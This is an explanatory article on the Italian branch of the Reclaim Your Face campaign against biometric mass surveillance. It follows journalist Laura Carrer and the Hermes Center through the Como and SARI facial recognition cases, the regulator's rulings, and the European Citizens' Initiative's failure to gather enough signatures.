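# Laura Carrer and the Reclaim Your Face campaign in Italy

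## Laura Carrer, the Hermes Center and the demand for a ban

Laura Carrer is an Italian journalist and researcher who writes about surveillance technology. She worked on facial recognition at the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights. From 2020, the Center led the Italian part of Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait, that can identify them. The campaign uses "biometric mass surveillance" to mean the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of such data on people, especially in public spaces.

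The campaign put its demand to the European Union through a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), which allows one million citizens to ask the European Commission to propose a law. The initiative closed in August 2022, far short of one million signatures. By then Italy had adopted a temporary ban on facial recognition in places open to the public, and in 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, which restricts some of the uses the campaign opposed. How much credit the campaigners can take for either law depends partly on exactly what they had asked for.

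### Carrer's work at the Center and in journalism

Carrer came to facial recognition through her work on freedom of information. According to an undated Hermes Center profile, she has a degree in sociology and another in communication and media studies, and wrote a thesis on how Italy's freedom of information law can help whistleblowers report corruption at work. At the time of the profile, she was assisting whistleblowers at the Italian chapter of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, and had managed a project there that helped journalists file information requests. Such requests later produced much of what the public knows about the Italian police's use of facial recognition.

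During the campaign Carrer worked in "Research and Advocacy" at the Center's Digital Rights Unit, and she signed Reclaim Your Face's *Week of actions*, an article on the Italian campaign's events of May 2022, with that affiliation. She wrote it with Riccardo Coluccini, a contributor to the national campaign. The two had earlier investigated the facial recognition cameras in a park in Como with the researcher Philip Di Salvo. In July 2023 Carrer published *Black Box*, a book on biometric systems and urban security. By July 2025 she was reporting for IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative magazine.

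It is unclear whether Carrer still belongs to the Center. The Hermes Center's undated member list includes her as a fellow of the Digital Rights Unit, but organisations often don't update such lists. Bergantino's *17° Convegno Annuale del Centro Nexa*, which announced the speakers for a conference in Turin on 15 December 2025, introduced her only as a journalist at IrpiMedia. Journalism was evidently her main public role by then.

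The Hermes Center is a civil rights organisation that says it works on transparency, accountability and freedom of speech online. It joined European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of such organisations, in 2018, according to EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2018).

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a string of numbers, which engineers call a template. JHR McGill's *Digital Borders* (2025) uses the phrase "quantifiable data templates". Fingerprints and gait can be converted in the same way. Two photographs of the same person should produce more similar strings than photographs of two different people, even if the light or the haircut has changed. The software scores how close a new string is to each stored one, and somebody has to choose how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold catches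 more of the people sought but also flags more strangers.

The Italian police bought SARI, their automatic image recognition system, in 2017. Carrer (2025) describes a search step by step in a set of slides, *SARI Schedatura del Dipartimento di Pubblica Sicurezza e Riconoscimento Facciale*. The software compares the image of a face with the police database of people whom the authorities have photographed and fingerprinted. It returns a list of photographs and names in order of similarity, with a percentage, and an officer of the State Police or the Carabinieri then confirms the match by eye. The officer's judgement matters a great deal, because the list has a name at the top even when the person in the picture is not in the database.

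Identification means searching for one face among many. Verification is a simpler task in which the software checks a face against a single template, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, so it cannot pick a stranger out of a crowd. Verification can still break the law, and Carrer and Coluccini's article gives an Italian example. Bocconi University in Milan monitored remote exams with a program called Respondus, which made a template of each student's face and checked that the same person stayed in front of the screen. In September 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the university €200,000, partly because it had no legal basis for processing biometric data.

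The law treats remote biometric identification differently depending on whether it happens in real time or afterwards. In real-time use, cameras scan people's faces as they pass and software immediately compares them with a database. Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* describes SARI Real Time, one of the SARI system's two versions, as working this way. The Interior Ministry's specifications, which the Hermes Center discussed in EDRi's *Chilling use of face recognition at Italian borders* (2021), called for video from at least two cameras, a watch-list of up to 10,000 people and equipment small enough for a backpack. The Garante rejected the real-time version in 2021. With the other version, SARI Enterprise, officers search with an image after the event.

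A live camera has to make a template of everyone who walks past, including the great majority who are of no interest to the police. A retrospective search can be limited to one suspect's photograph, but it doesn't have to be. Officers could run every face in a recording of a demonstration through the database the next morning, and the delay would not make the people in the square any more anonymous.

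### The coalition

Twelve civil society groups launched Reclaim Your Face in November 2020, with EDRi coordinating the campaign. Their first petition had over 5,000 signatures by the middle of that month, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice by the American privacy organisation EPIC. By late January 2021 the coalition had more than 30 member organisations and almost 14,000 signatures, as EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) reported. The petition had no legal force and was separate from the later citizens' initiative.

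EDRi planned the work in two phases. In the first, national groups would investigate and challenge local uses of the technology, write to mayors and work with journalists. In the second, the citizens' initiative would combine those efforts into one demand to the EU. More than half of the organisations in the coalition came from outside EDRi's network. EDRi sought out anti-racist, migrant and LGBTQI+ groups because, in its view, the people they represent were already the most heavily surveilled.

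In Italy, Reclaim Your Face counted the Hermes Center among the organisations leading the movement. Nine others active in Italy joined as partners: Associazione Luca Coscioni, Certi Diritti, CILD, Eumans, info.nodes, Privacy Network, Progetto Winston Smith, StraLi and The Good Lobby. Several had other main concerns. Certi Diritti, for instance, campaigns for LGBT rights, and StraLi brings strategic court cases. Carrer was a researcher at one of these ten organisations, so the campaign's statements don't necessarily represent her views.

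### The text of the demand

The Commission registered the initiative on 7 January 2021 under the title "Civil society initiative for a ban on biometric mass surveillance practices". In the summary the European Commission (2021) published that day, the organisers asked for a legal act that would permanently end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" insofar as these "can lead to mass surveillance or any undue interference with fundamental rights". Wahl (2021), in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*, adds that the demand covered both the development and use of intrusive systems by public and private bodies, wherever these systems could interfere with people's rights unnecessarily or disproportionately.

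The demand is narrower than a ban on all facial recognition. Using facial recognition to unlock your own phone is neither indiscriminate nor arbitrarily targeted. On an ordinary reading, neither is a search for one identified suspect in a serious crime, although a campaigner could object that the database behind the search is itself arbitrary. In other ways the demand is broader, covering voices, gait and any other biometric data, and cameras in supermarkets as well as those used by police. Its scope depends largely on the words "undue", "unnecessary" and "disproportionate", and the organisers left it to the Commission, and later to legislators and courts, to decide where they apply.

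EDRi treated registration itself as a victory because many politicians and analysts had said the EU had no power to legislate on the matter. Wahl is more cautious, noting that the Commission had found the initiative legally admissible but had not yet examined its substance.

The Hermes Center has since broadened its position. It belongs to the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, a network of Italian organisations that also includes Amnesty International Italia, The Good Lobby, Privacy Network and StraLi. In a statement from the Hermes Center (2026), the network's spokesperson, Laura Ferrari, called for a total ban on biometric recognition systems, whether used in real time or after the event. The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali (2026) repeated this demand to the Italian parliament that July. How the law compares with the campaign's demand therefore depends on whether the 2021 or the 2026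 demand is used.

### Why the campaign wanted a ban

Most of the campaign's arguments start from the loss of anonymity. People can leave their phones at home, but they take their faces into every street and station. In Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*, Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warned of "Internet-style" tracking in the offline world. The coalition itself described people as walking barcodes.

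On its Italian page, the campaign uses a hypothetical example to ask whether a hospital should be able to stop someone from visiting a relative because they attended a demonstration when they were younger. It also argues that people under constant observation censor themselves. The campaign's real cases, such as French police drones over peaceful demonstrators, are evidence that the authorities watch protests, but not that people stay at home as a result.

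Carrer's journalism provides firmer evidence, though about surveillance tools other than facial recognition. In *The government wants to criminalise social struggles*, Bagnoli and Carrer (2025) examined court papers from three Italian investigations, into sea rescue organisations, a Milan housing committee and a group of anarchists in Turin. Investigators had used wiretaps, hidden microphones or spyware, and the main charges failed in all three cases. The reporters concluded that the real aim was to map activist groups. Three cases chosen by journalists cannot establish how common this is. But a judge had approved tapping 40 phone numbers in the Milan case, which is a reason to doubt that judicial authorisation alone will keep surveillance of activists within bounds.

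The argument from discrimination rests, in Italy, on who is in the database. For 2022 Carrer's slides give the following composition:

| Origin of the person photographed | Records in the police database, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Italian | 3,289,196 |
| Other European | 1,654,917 |
| Non-European | 13,516,259 |
| Total | 18,460,372 |

These are records, and one person may have several, but the imbalance still follows from the rules on who is entered in the database. Besides offenders and people under investigation, it holds asylum seekers, irregular migrants and, according to Carrer, anyone who renews a residence permit. Foreign residents who have never been in trouble will therefore be in it, unlike most Italians with equally clean records. Even software that recognised all faces equally well would produce its false matches mostly among foreigners. The Hermes Center had made this point in February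 2021, citing an earlier count by the magazine *Wired Italia*, which found that eight in ten people in the database were foreign. The center asked the Interior Ministry to publish its evaluations of the algorithms, figures on their use and data on the faces in the database.

Reclaim Your Face also objects to the technology's errors, citing the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where, according to the BBC, police cameras wrongly flagged some 2,000 people as possible criminals. Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts in a large crowd. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera, five of them are on a watch-list, and the software raises a false alarm for one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 50 innocent people and at most five wanted ones, so at least nine alerts in ten will be wrong. Systems have improved greatly since 2017, and Kayyali (2025), in *The High Stakes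 of Biometric Surveillance*, calls them "increasingly accurate" while maintaining that they threaten rights. The threat to rights is now the campaign's sounder argument, because better software reduces errors but makes tracking more effective, which strengthens the objections about anonymity and protest.

Carrer has argued her case in different ways. In 2022, she and Coluccini wrote that biometric surveillance was spreading into every sphere of life and that "the only solution is to call for a ban on these technologies". This concluded a passage about exam software, so "these technologies" included more than the cameras in public spaces that the campaign focused on. The publisher's summary of Carrer (2023), in *Black Box*, emphasises bias in systems that look neutral. In her 2025 slides, she mainly objects to secrecy, citing opaque algorithms, excessive police discretion and appeals to national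 security. She contrasts this with Essex Police in Britain, who use live facial recognition but publish their results and impact assessments. The slides contain no call for a ban, and a campaigner for a total ban would be unlikely to choose a force that scans crowds as a model. She argues there for public scrutiny, which someone could support while still wanting the police to use facial recognition.

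### The case for police use

Supporters first cite the cases where speed matters most, such as an imminent terrorist attack, an abducted child or a missing person. The AI Act makes exceptions for such purposes even in its restrictions on real-time use. In everyday detective work, no officer can search 18 million records by hand, but software can reduce them to a short list, which makes a blurred security camera image useful. Polizia Moderna, the State Police's magazine, rates the forensic service's algorithms among the most efficient in the world and emphasizes the experience of its operators. Digital Freedom Fund's *Law Enforcement and Facial Recognition Technologies in Italy*, an activist's account, mentions press reports that the system helped identify suspects in a rape and an attempted murder.

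The same activist complains that such reports were for a long time the only news of the system's use. They cannot show how many searches failed or identified the wrong person. *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang*, published by AlgorithmWatch, one of the campaign's partners, goes further and says that numerous studies, with some exceptions, have found no effect on crime or safety. This counters the claim that cameras make cities safer, but it does not really address the case of a detective who has one photograph and no name, because a tool can solve individual crimes without changing the crime rate. The campaign's better argument against that use is about what it leads to.

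Carrer argues in the slides that searching after the event can drift towards real-time use, and that what the police do with SARI today will set the limits for similar systems later. She notes that searches rose from 79,362 in 2022 to 131,023 in 2023, a year in which crime fell by 5.5%, and to 181,705 in 2024. The figures show a tool becoming routine, but they do not show misuse, and a police force could cite the fall in crime in its own favour. The criminologist Gabriele Baratto, whose interview about a 2026 draft decree appears in eCrime's *Baratto*, shares the worry about drift but does not ask for a ban. In Baratto's view, privacy safeguards stop an exceptional investigative measure from becoming ordinary surveillance of the public.

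The Italian government says it has provided them. Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi promised "no Big Brother" and no mass filing of citizens when he presented the government's rules on police use of AI in 2026. He said the police may not use databases of faces collected wholesale from the web, or take a decision against anyone solely because the software found a match. Padella (2026) quotes and questions these assurances in *AI Act all'italiana*. The Hermes Center's network has a more practical difficulty with such promises, because outsiders can rarely check them. When it has asked how the police use biometric recognition, the authorities have repeatedly invoked state secrecy.

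## Investigating facial recognition and complaining to the regulator

Outsiders could rarely observe Italian facial recognition systems in use, so the campaigners began by requesting documents. Italy's freedom of information law lets people request documents from public bodies, and a city that buys cameras produces tenders, emails and technical reports. If the documents contained evidence that a system was unlawful, the Garante could order its operator to stop. This route did not require a new law or a million signatures. But the Garante makes its own decisions, and some of its inquiries began long before the campaign, so the order of events matters when deciding who deserves credit.

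### The cameras in Como

In September 2018 the Chinese technology company Huawei approached Como, a city near the Swiss border, to show officials its "smart city" products. The city then held a tender for a facial recognition system. A2A Smart City, part of an Italian energy group, was the only bidder. In 2019 six cameras running Huawei's technology went up over a public garden near the railway station.

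Carrer, Coluccini and Di Salvo worked this out from documents they obtained through freedom of information requests. They published their investigation in *Wired Italia* in June 2020 and retold it in Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*. At the time, Carrer headed FOIA4journalists, the Transparency International project through which they requested the city's data protection impact assessment. Coluccini was a freelance journalist and the Hermes Center's vice-president, and Di Salvo was a researcher at a university in Lugano.

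The system could search passers-by for anyone on a blacklist. It could also detect loitering, abandoned packages and people crossing a forbidden line, while a "red list" exempted VIPs from being recorded. The city left these functions out of its impact assessment, which is supposed to identify the risks of handling personal data. Officials had written the assessment only after awarding the contract, and they considered neither the accuracy of the algorithm nor the risk to privacy. The reporters also found that the city's project closely resembled Huawei's pitch, including its wording. A2A's technical report referred to Asian people as "yellow", and the city did not object.

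In 2016 hundreds of migrants camped in the park after failing to cross the Swiss border, four kilometres away. The emergency lasted three months, but in a document that the reporters obtained, the head of the municipal police still cited it as a cause of "inevitable degradation problems" and insecurity. The area's chief of police told the reporters that the province was one of the safest in Italy and that the station area had no particular crime problem. Reclaim Your Face later wrote that the cameras' location was no coincidence. The municipal police document supports that, but it shows only how officials justified the cameras, not that anyone used them to identify migrants.

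On 26 February 2020, about four months before the *Wired Italia* article, the Garante ordered Como to suspend facial recognition. The reporters credit their earlier inquiries. In January 2019 A2A had told the city by email that it was contacting the Garante. The reporters infer from the Garante's decision that A2A never did, and that the Garante opened its investigation after their own request for information. This is plausible, since neither the city nor its supplier had much reason to invite an inquiry, but it is the reporters' own interpretation of events they took part in.

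The Garante's reasoning was narrower than the reporters' criticisms. According to *Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, Como had relied on a 2009 law about municipal video surveillance and a 2018 decree about data processing by law enforcement. The Garante agreed that the decree applied, but the decree allows the processing of biometric data only when it is strictly necessary, has sufficient safeguards and is specifically provided for by EU or Italian law. No such law existed, so Como could keep its cameras only for ordinary video surveillance. The same objection would have applied to any other Italian city with the same plan, however accurate its software, though Parliament could remove the objection by passing a law.

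In January 2020 A2A won a second contract with Como, worth €261,777 a year, which included more cameras with facial recognition. The city installed them elsewhere in May, three months after the Garante's order, and said it was keeping them switched off for future use. In August local newspapers reported that the cameras had failed the city's tests because they did not recognise faces. The city blamed a software update. When the researchers returned to the park in May 2022, the cameras there were still in place, with facial recognition turned off.

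Reclaim Your Face has said the shutdown in Como came after "the work of activists and a journalistic investigation". That is fair to the three reporters if it refers to their requests and not to the published article. But the campaign launched almost nine months after the Garante's order, so the shutdown was not one of its results. The campaign did gain a well-documented example and two contributors who knew how to find more examples.

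### SARI and the arrivals on the coasts

The Garante's inquiry into SARI began even earlier, in November 2017, after a news article about the system. Parsec 3.26, a company from Lecce, supplied SARI to the police that year. In July 2018 the Garante cleared SARI Enterprise, the version that searches after the event. According to IrpiMedia's *Lo scontro Viminale-Garante della privacy sul riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale*, an investigation that Coluccini published in January 2021, the Garante did so because it accepted that the software only sped up existing police work. Officers already searched the police database by hand, entering details such as eye colour and distinguishing marks.

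RPLT, another law firm, noted that the contrast between this decision and the one on Como had caused a stir among specialists. Looking up one photograph does differ from scanning everyone in a park. But the comparison with manual work has become much less convincing, because by 2024 the police were running about 500 searches a day, and it is hard to believe that officers would have done nearly as many by hand.

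The inquiry into SARI Real Time stalled. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, Coluccini's freedom of information requests showed that correspondence between the Interior Ministry and the Garante had stopped when the Garante asked for an impact assessment. The ministry went ahead with an upgrade anyway. It sounded out the market in June 2020 and opened contract negotiations that November, with a budget of €246,000 that included money from the EU's Internal Security Fund. Its notice to suppliers described the real-time version as a "tactical system" for monitoring landings and related illegal activities, filming them and identifying those involved.

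The Hermes Center covered the story in February 2021, in the article on Italian borders that EDRi published a week before the citizens' initiative was due to open. The Center took the facts about the contract from IrpiMedia and added the political argument that such surveillance is especially dangerous for people escaping violence and disaster, and that only a ban would prevent it.

On 16 April 2021 the Garante announced that it had rejected SARI Real Time, giving two main reasons in its press release, *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021). First, the ministry's papers identified no law that authorised this use of biometric data, the same problem the Garante had found in Como. Second, live scanning would take in everyone in view, including people at political demonstrations. The ministry had said it would delete the images immediately, but the Garante replied that the system would still process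 everyone's face and would move policing from watching particular individuals towards "the possibility of universal surveillance".

The Garante also said that an adequate law would have to define when the police may use such a system and whom they may put on a watch-list, without leaving officers wide discretion. The law would also have to address false matches and how well the software works on ethnic minorities. The Hermes Center wanted a ban with no exceptions for the police, but the Garante had set out conditions for using live facial recognition, which a government that disliked the ruling could use as a guide to drafting a law.

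Carrer and Coluccini, in *Italy wins*, presented the decision as a victory. *Initial wins in Italy just two months after the launch* (2021), a version of their article published by EDRi, called the decision a milestone reached by the campaign. In the text of both articles, Carrer and Coluccini are more careful than the headlines. They explain that the inquiry dated from 2017, three years before the coalition formed, and claim only that the Hermes Center had pressed the Garante to finish it.

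The timing is the best argument for giving the campaigners some credit. According to the Hermes Center, the Garante was still waiting for the impact assessment in February 2021. By mid-April it had received one and ruled on it. Coluccini's article may have shamed the ministry into sending the document, though the ministry also had its own reason to hurry, because it was spending money on a system it had no clearance to use. The Garante did not mention the campaign in its press release.

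The police said they had never used the real-time version, so the decision prevented its launch. It did not restrict SARI Enterprise. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), which lists the campaign's achievements, also credits the Garante with adopting the moratorium, but it was parliament that adopted it.

The day after the announcement, the Hermes Center appeared on a television programme with a member of the Garante's board and was assured that 287 municipalities with ministry funding for new cameras would not be able to use biometric technology. But the Garante's ruling covered only one system, and a different one was installed in Rome's Olympic Stadium that same year. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium*, reports that cameras at the entrances took seven photographs of each spectator whenever the system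 was active. The operators kept the photographs for seven days with the names and seat numbers on the tickets, so that after a crime they could compare a suspect's face with the faces of everyone who had attended.

IrpiMedia first reported on the stadium in 2023, but the Garante did not inspect the system until August 2024. In May 2025 it told the Interior Ministry that the cameras had operated "in the continued absence of an adequate legal basis", and the ministry suspended them the next day. The legal argument had hardly changed since the Como case, but applying it to the stadium took four years because someone first had to discover the system and then get the regulator to inspect it.

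### The report on border technology

In February 2022 the Hermes Center published a longer study of how the Italian authorities identify migrants. EDRi summarised it in *Technologies for border surveillance and control in Italy* (2022) without naming its authors. In *Tecnologie per il controllo delle frontiere in Italia*, a message to a mailing list, the lawyer Blengino thanks the Center and then Carrer and Coluccini by name for their work. They probably wrote the study, though this message is weaker evidence than a credit in the study itself would be.

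Besides cameras, the study examines the reception centres known as hotspots, where arriving migrants give fingerprints and facial images in exchange for reception and information about continuing their journey. They often have little idea where the data will go. The images enter the police database that SARI searches, and the Center concluded that the authorities automatically treat everyone in it as a suspect. That is too strong, because most searches will never show an officer a given person's photograph, though each one carries a small risk of a false match.

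The Center asked the government and parliament to separate migrants' data from criminal records. It also wanted the Interior Ministry to say how long it keeps the data and to allow independent tests of the algorithms every six months. The first request seems to have had little effect. In her 2025 slides, Carrer describes a database that still combines the two and that grew by 992,093 records in 2023.

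Researchers took years to obtain even basic figures. In 2022 the Center could not establish how many people were in the database. Activists sent informal questionnaires to police headquarters, prosecutors and municipalities without success, according to the account published by Digital Freedom Fund. In May 2024 they filed freedom of information requests together with IrpiMedia. Carrer credits the annual search figures to a legal battle fought by IrpiMedia and StraLi, one of the campaign's partners. The figures had not been public before, and nobody else seems to have been trying to get them.

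### Bocconi and Clearview AI

Reclaim Your Face also counted two fines among its Italian successes. Its part in them was very different.

In the Bocconi case, Carrer and Coluccini explained the decision to the public. Their article does not mention who complained about the exam software, or any role for the campaign in the proceedings. The Garante established the facts. Bocconi had maintained that the program processed no biometric data, because only a professor identified students, by comparing them with an initial photograph. This contradicted the university's own privacy policy and the software's maker, which told the Garante that the program built biometric templates.

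Bocconi could not rely on the students' consent either, because the Garante held that students facing an exam for a legally recognised degree are in too weak a position to refuse freely. It also found that the university had not told them enough about what the software did, and that the automated reports on their behaviour amounted to profiling. Carrer and Coluccini argued that the decision would prevent other universities from using similar software, when at least ten had been using or planning to use some kind of exam monitoring. The reasoning does extend to any program that makes templates of students' faces, but the fine is very weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

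The strongest case is Clearview AI, an American company that sells a search engine for faces, built on photographs collected from the internet. Several individuals, including Coluccini, complained to the Garante about it, as did the Hermes Center and Privacy Network. In May 2021 the Center also joined Privacy International, the Austrian group noyb and Greece's Homo Digitalis in filing submissions to regulators in five countries. The campaign does not name Carrer among the complainants.

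In March 2022 the Garante fined Clearview €20 million, which the campaign describes as the highest amount possible. It also ordered the company to erase its data on people in Italy and banned it from collecting more. The regulator chose the amount and the orders, but the campaigners had already asked it to act when it ruled. They cannot show that they had done so in the Bocconi case. The Greek authority imposed a fine of the same size that July, after a complaint by Homo Digitalis. By then the French and British regulators had also ruled against the company, so it is harder to attribute the Italian result to one unusually strict authority.

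Collecting the money and verifying the deletion are harder. Italians cannot search Clearview's database themselves to see whether their faces are still there. When the campaign listed the decision as a win in August 2022, five months after the fine, it did not report any payment or deletion.

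## Collecting signatures and why the initiative fell short

Complaining to the Garante about Clearview took only a few people and organisations, but the citizens' initiative needed a million signatures. Reclaim Your Face collected almost 80,000 in seventeen and a half months. Its organisers cited the pandemic and their refusal to buy targeted advertising. Both probably reduced the number of signatures, but neither explains much of the gap of about 920,000.

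### The rules

An initiative needs at least seven organisers from seven EU countries, according to *European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), a set of statistics from the ECI Forum, the EU's advice service for organisers. Reclaim Your Face's official representatives were Diego Naranjo, who helped launch the campaign, and Coluccini. Before registering a proposal, the Commission checks that it is not manifestly outside the Commission's powers. Organisers then have six months to start collecting signatures. Reclaim Your Face started collecting on 17 February 2021, six weeks after registration.

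Signature collection normally lasts 12 months, so it would have ended on 16 February 2022. A temporary EU regulation of July 2020 allowed longer deadlines because of the pandemic (cited in European Commission, 2023), and the campaign had until 1 August 2022.

According to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, only EU citizens old enough to vote in European elections could sign, wherever they lived. The rule excluded many of the people the campaign most wanted to protect. Most records in the Italian police database are of non-Europeans, who could not sign however long they had lived in Italy. EDRi called the rule unfair and asked the EU to accept signatures from all residents.

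Signatories also had to identify themselves, so that national authorities could check that they existed and had the right to sign. German and French citizens gave their address and date of birth. Italians, like citizens of 17 other countries, gave the type and number of an identity document. People who had signed the coalition's earlier petition had to sign again.

An initiative needs a million signatures overall and a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. The minimum is the country's number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the total number of seats, which was 705 at the time. Italy had 76 seats, so its minimum was 53,580. The campaign's page also ties the minimum to a country's seats and refers to the thresholds in force since February 2020. An initiative can succeed without reaching the Italian minimum if it reaches the minimum in seven other countries.

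If the initiative had succeeded, the Commission would have had to meet the organisers and publish a formal reply explaining what it would do, or why it would do nothing, but it would not have had to propose a ban. EDRi's 2021 guide for supporters, *Who, What, Why?*, described the procedure as "legally binding on the European Commission", but only the duty to respond is binding. The Commission had already turned down a successful initiative called One of Us, which called for an end to EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos. Its organisers sued and lost, and the European Court of Justice rejected their final appeal in 2019.

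### Collecting in Italy

Italians could sign on the campaign's website by choosing their nationality and entering their name and document details, which the system encrypted and stored in a contractor's database. Germany's federal information security office had checked the system. Only designated organisers had a key, and they could use it only to send the signatures for verification, so EDRi could not tell supporters whether their signatures were in the database. It could send updates only to people who had chosen to leave contact details. These precautions were sensible for a privacy campaign, but they made it harder to ask signatories to recruit their friends.

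Signing on paper took more effort. Signers had to complete every field of the Italian form (Reclaim Your Face, 2021) in block capitals, including the document number. Each nationality needed its own form, so a German student at a stand in Milan could not sign the same sheet as an Italian friend.

EDRi began recruiting volunteers to collect signatures on the street in February 2022, with *Join our bootcamp and Reclaim Your Face* (2022). It offered them a three-hour online workshop, probably on 25 February, nine days after collection would have closed without the extension. Each volunteer was to collect at least 50 signatures. The campaign eventually trained over 80 people from more than seven countries, and activists in Italy were among those who collected on the street. If 80 volunteers had each collected 50 signatures, they would have added 4,000, or 0.4% of the million needed.

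On 10 May 2022 the Hermes Center set up stands in Milan, Turin and Rome with two of its partners, StraLi and CILD. Activists stood outside universities and in city centres, talked to passers-by about biometric surveillance and gave out stickers, booklets, T-shirts and bags. The introduction to Reclaim Your Face's article about the week lists Como instead of Rome, but the detailed description of the stands and the campaign's later summary both list Rome. The campaign did not say how many people signed.

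That week Coluccini and his Hermes Center colleague Davide Del Monte also spoke at an event with the Greens-European Free Alliance, a group in the European Parliament. They argued that Italy needed to keep pressing for a lasting EU ban because its own moratorium was temporary. The researchers then showed representatives of the group and Czech journalists around the park in Como, where a local journalist, Andrea Quadroni, told them about the migrants who had camped there in 2016. The parliamentary group included the trip in a short documentary, and Czech national television and radio published reports about the Italian campaign. This coverage was useful publicity for the European campaign, but probably reached few potential Italian signatories.

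Carrer's documented part in collecting signatures is small. She co-wrote the article about the week and was probably among "the researchers" who returned to the park, since she had worked on the Como investigation. The article does not mention her speaking or collecting signatures. Coluccini was more prominent, as a speaker and as one of the initiative's two official representatives.

### How far short it fell

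In its closing statement, the campaign reported almost 80,000 signatures. *Shades of success* (2025), an ECI Forum article about three initiatives, put the total at 78,000. The total is the organisers' own count. National authorities verify signatures after organisers submit them, and the ECI Forum lists only "reported" signatures for initiatives that failed.

There appears to be no public count of Italian signatures. Almost 30,000 of the signatories were German, which leaves about 50,000 for the other 26 countries combined. Even if all of these had been Italian, Italy would have missed its minimum of 53,580. Germany missed its minimum of 67,680 by more than half.

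The campaign had over 61,000 signatures when the European Parliament voted on a report about police use of AI in early October 2021, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard*. That is an average of roughly 260 a day since the launch, compared with about 65 a day afterwards. To reach a million by the extended deadline, it needed nearly 1,900 a day. An earlier figure from ActuIA (2021), a news site about AI, shows that the slowdown came well before October:

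| Period | Signatures added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February to early June 2021 | about 54,000 | about 510 |
| Early June to early October 2021 | about 7,000 | about 55 |
| Early October 2021 to 1 August 2022 | almost 19,000 | about 65 |

Two thirds of the signatures came in the first three and a half months. If the campaign had kept up that pace to the end, it would still have collected only about 270,000. The extension added only about 11,000, at 65 signatures a day.

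### Why so few people signed

Alberto Alemanno told Euronews (2025) that only 14 of 121 registered initiatives had reached a million signatures, and called the procedure "little known and underused". He founded The Good Lobby, whose Italian branch was a partner in Reclaim Your Face. The campaign collected more signatures than the weakest initiatives. By late 2023, 13 initiatives had ended with fewer than 10,000, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023).

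The pandemic made street collection difficult. The ECI Forum's *Post-Covid campaigning* (2022) reported that successful initiatives had collected an average of 40% of their signatures on paper. If all of Reclaim Your Face's signatures came from its website, and paper signatures would have made up 40% of its total in normal times, it would have reached about 133,000. The campaign collected fastest in the spring of 2021, when restrictions were still tight in much of Europe, and slowed as they eased that summer. Stop Finning, an initiative against the trade in shark fins, also lost momentum in the pandemic, but it passed 1.1 million signatures with help from influencers, according to the ECI Forum.

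The campaign said that all six initiatives that had succeeded by August 2022 had used targeted advertisements on social media, but it did not say how it knew. Even if this is true, it does not show that advertising would have been enough, because most of the failed initiatives may have advertised too. The campaign's budget was another obstacle. Even if it had spent all its declared funding on advertisements, each additional signature would have had to cost about five cents to close the gap.

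A later initiative also shows that a campaign can succeed without an advertising budget. In 2025 a two-person team calling for a ban on conversion practices, which try to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, had fewer than 250,000 signatures with ten days left. Then the Belgian singer Angèle promised on Instagram to kiss her dog for every fan who signed. Other artists joined in, and the initiative passed a million signatures the day before it closed, according to the ECI Forum's *One million signatures in ten days* (2025). One supporter spent €150 on advertising, which the organiser said was more than the team's whole budget. Reclaim Your Face could have asked a singer for help without tracking anybody, though it is unclear whether the singer's fans would have signed a petition about biometric data.

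Declared funding is a poor guide to success in general. Reclaim Your Face declared €46,786, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi. By February 2026, when the official count of successful initiatives stood at 14, at least four of them had declared less:

| Initiative | Declared funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on conversion practices | €0 | Succeeded |
| Cohesion policy for the equality of the regions | about €11,900 | Succeeded |
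| Stop Finning | about €17,400 | Succeeded |
| Stop Vivisection | about €23,700 | Succeeded |
| Reclaim Your Face | €46,786 | Almost 80,000 signatures |
| Good Clothes, Fair Pay | €730,516 | About 216,100 signatures |

Good Clothes, Fair Pay, which campaigned for living wages in the clothing industry, had about €3.40 in declared funding per signature, while Reclaim Your Face had about €0.60. More money would surely have helped, but these figures give little reason to think that any plausible amount would have brought in a million signatures. They also exclude free publicity, which helped the initiative on conversion practices far more than money did.

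There is better evidence that the demand for personal data puts people off. In the European Commission's *Organisers' assessment of the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2023), a survey with 16 replies, seven organisers mentioned this reluctance, more than mentioned any other difficulty in collecting signatures. Five mentioned low awareness of the procedure. Campaigners for reform at citizens-initiative.eu want to abolish the requirement for document numbers. People worried about surveillance may be especially unwilling to type an identity card number into a website, but that is conjecture. Italians have been willing to do it for other causes, giving over 2.2 million signatures to the 14 successful initiatives, more than any other nationality except Germans.

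The size of the coalition's audience probably mattered most. Its 76 organisations had over half a million supporters in total, by the campaign's own count, so it would have fallen far short even if every supporter had signed. Ban Fossil Fuel Advertising and Sponsorships, which collected signatures from October 2021 to October 2022, had only about 20 organisations behind it, but they included Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth Europe. It reported around 280,000 signatures, according to the ECI Forum's *What can you achieve with the European Citizens' Initiative?*. It also declared over three times as much funding, so the difference may not be due to audience size alone. In the Commission's survey, organisers credited support from NGOs, influencers and large petition platforms such as Avaaz. Some added that big organisations hesitate to invest in a procedure they consider weak.

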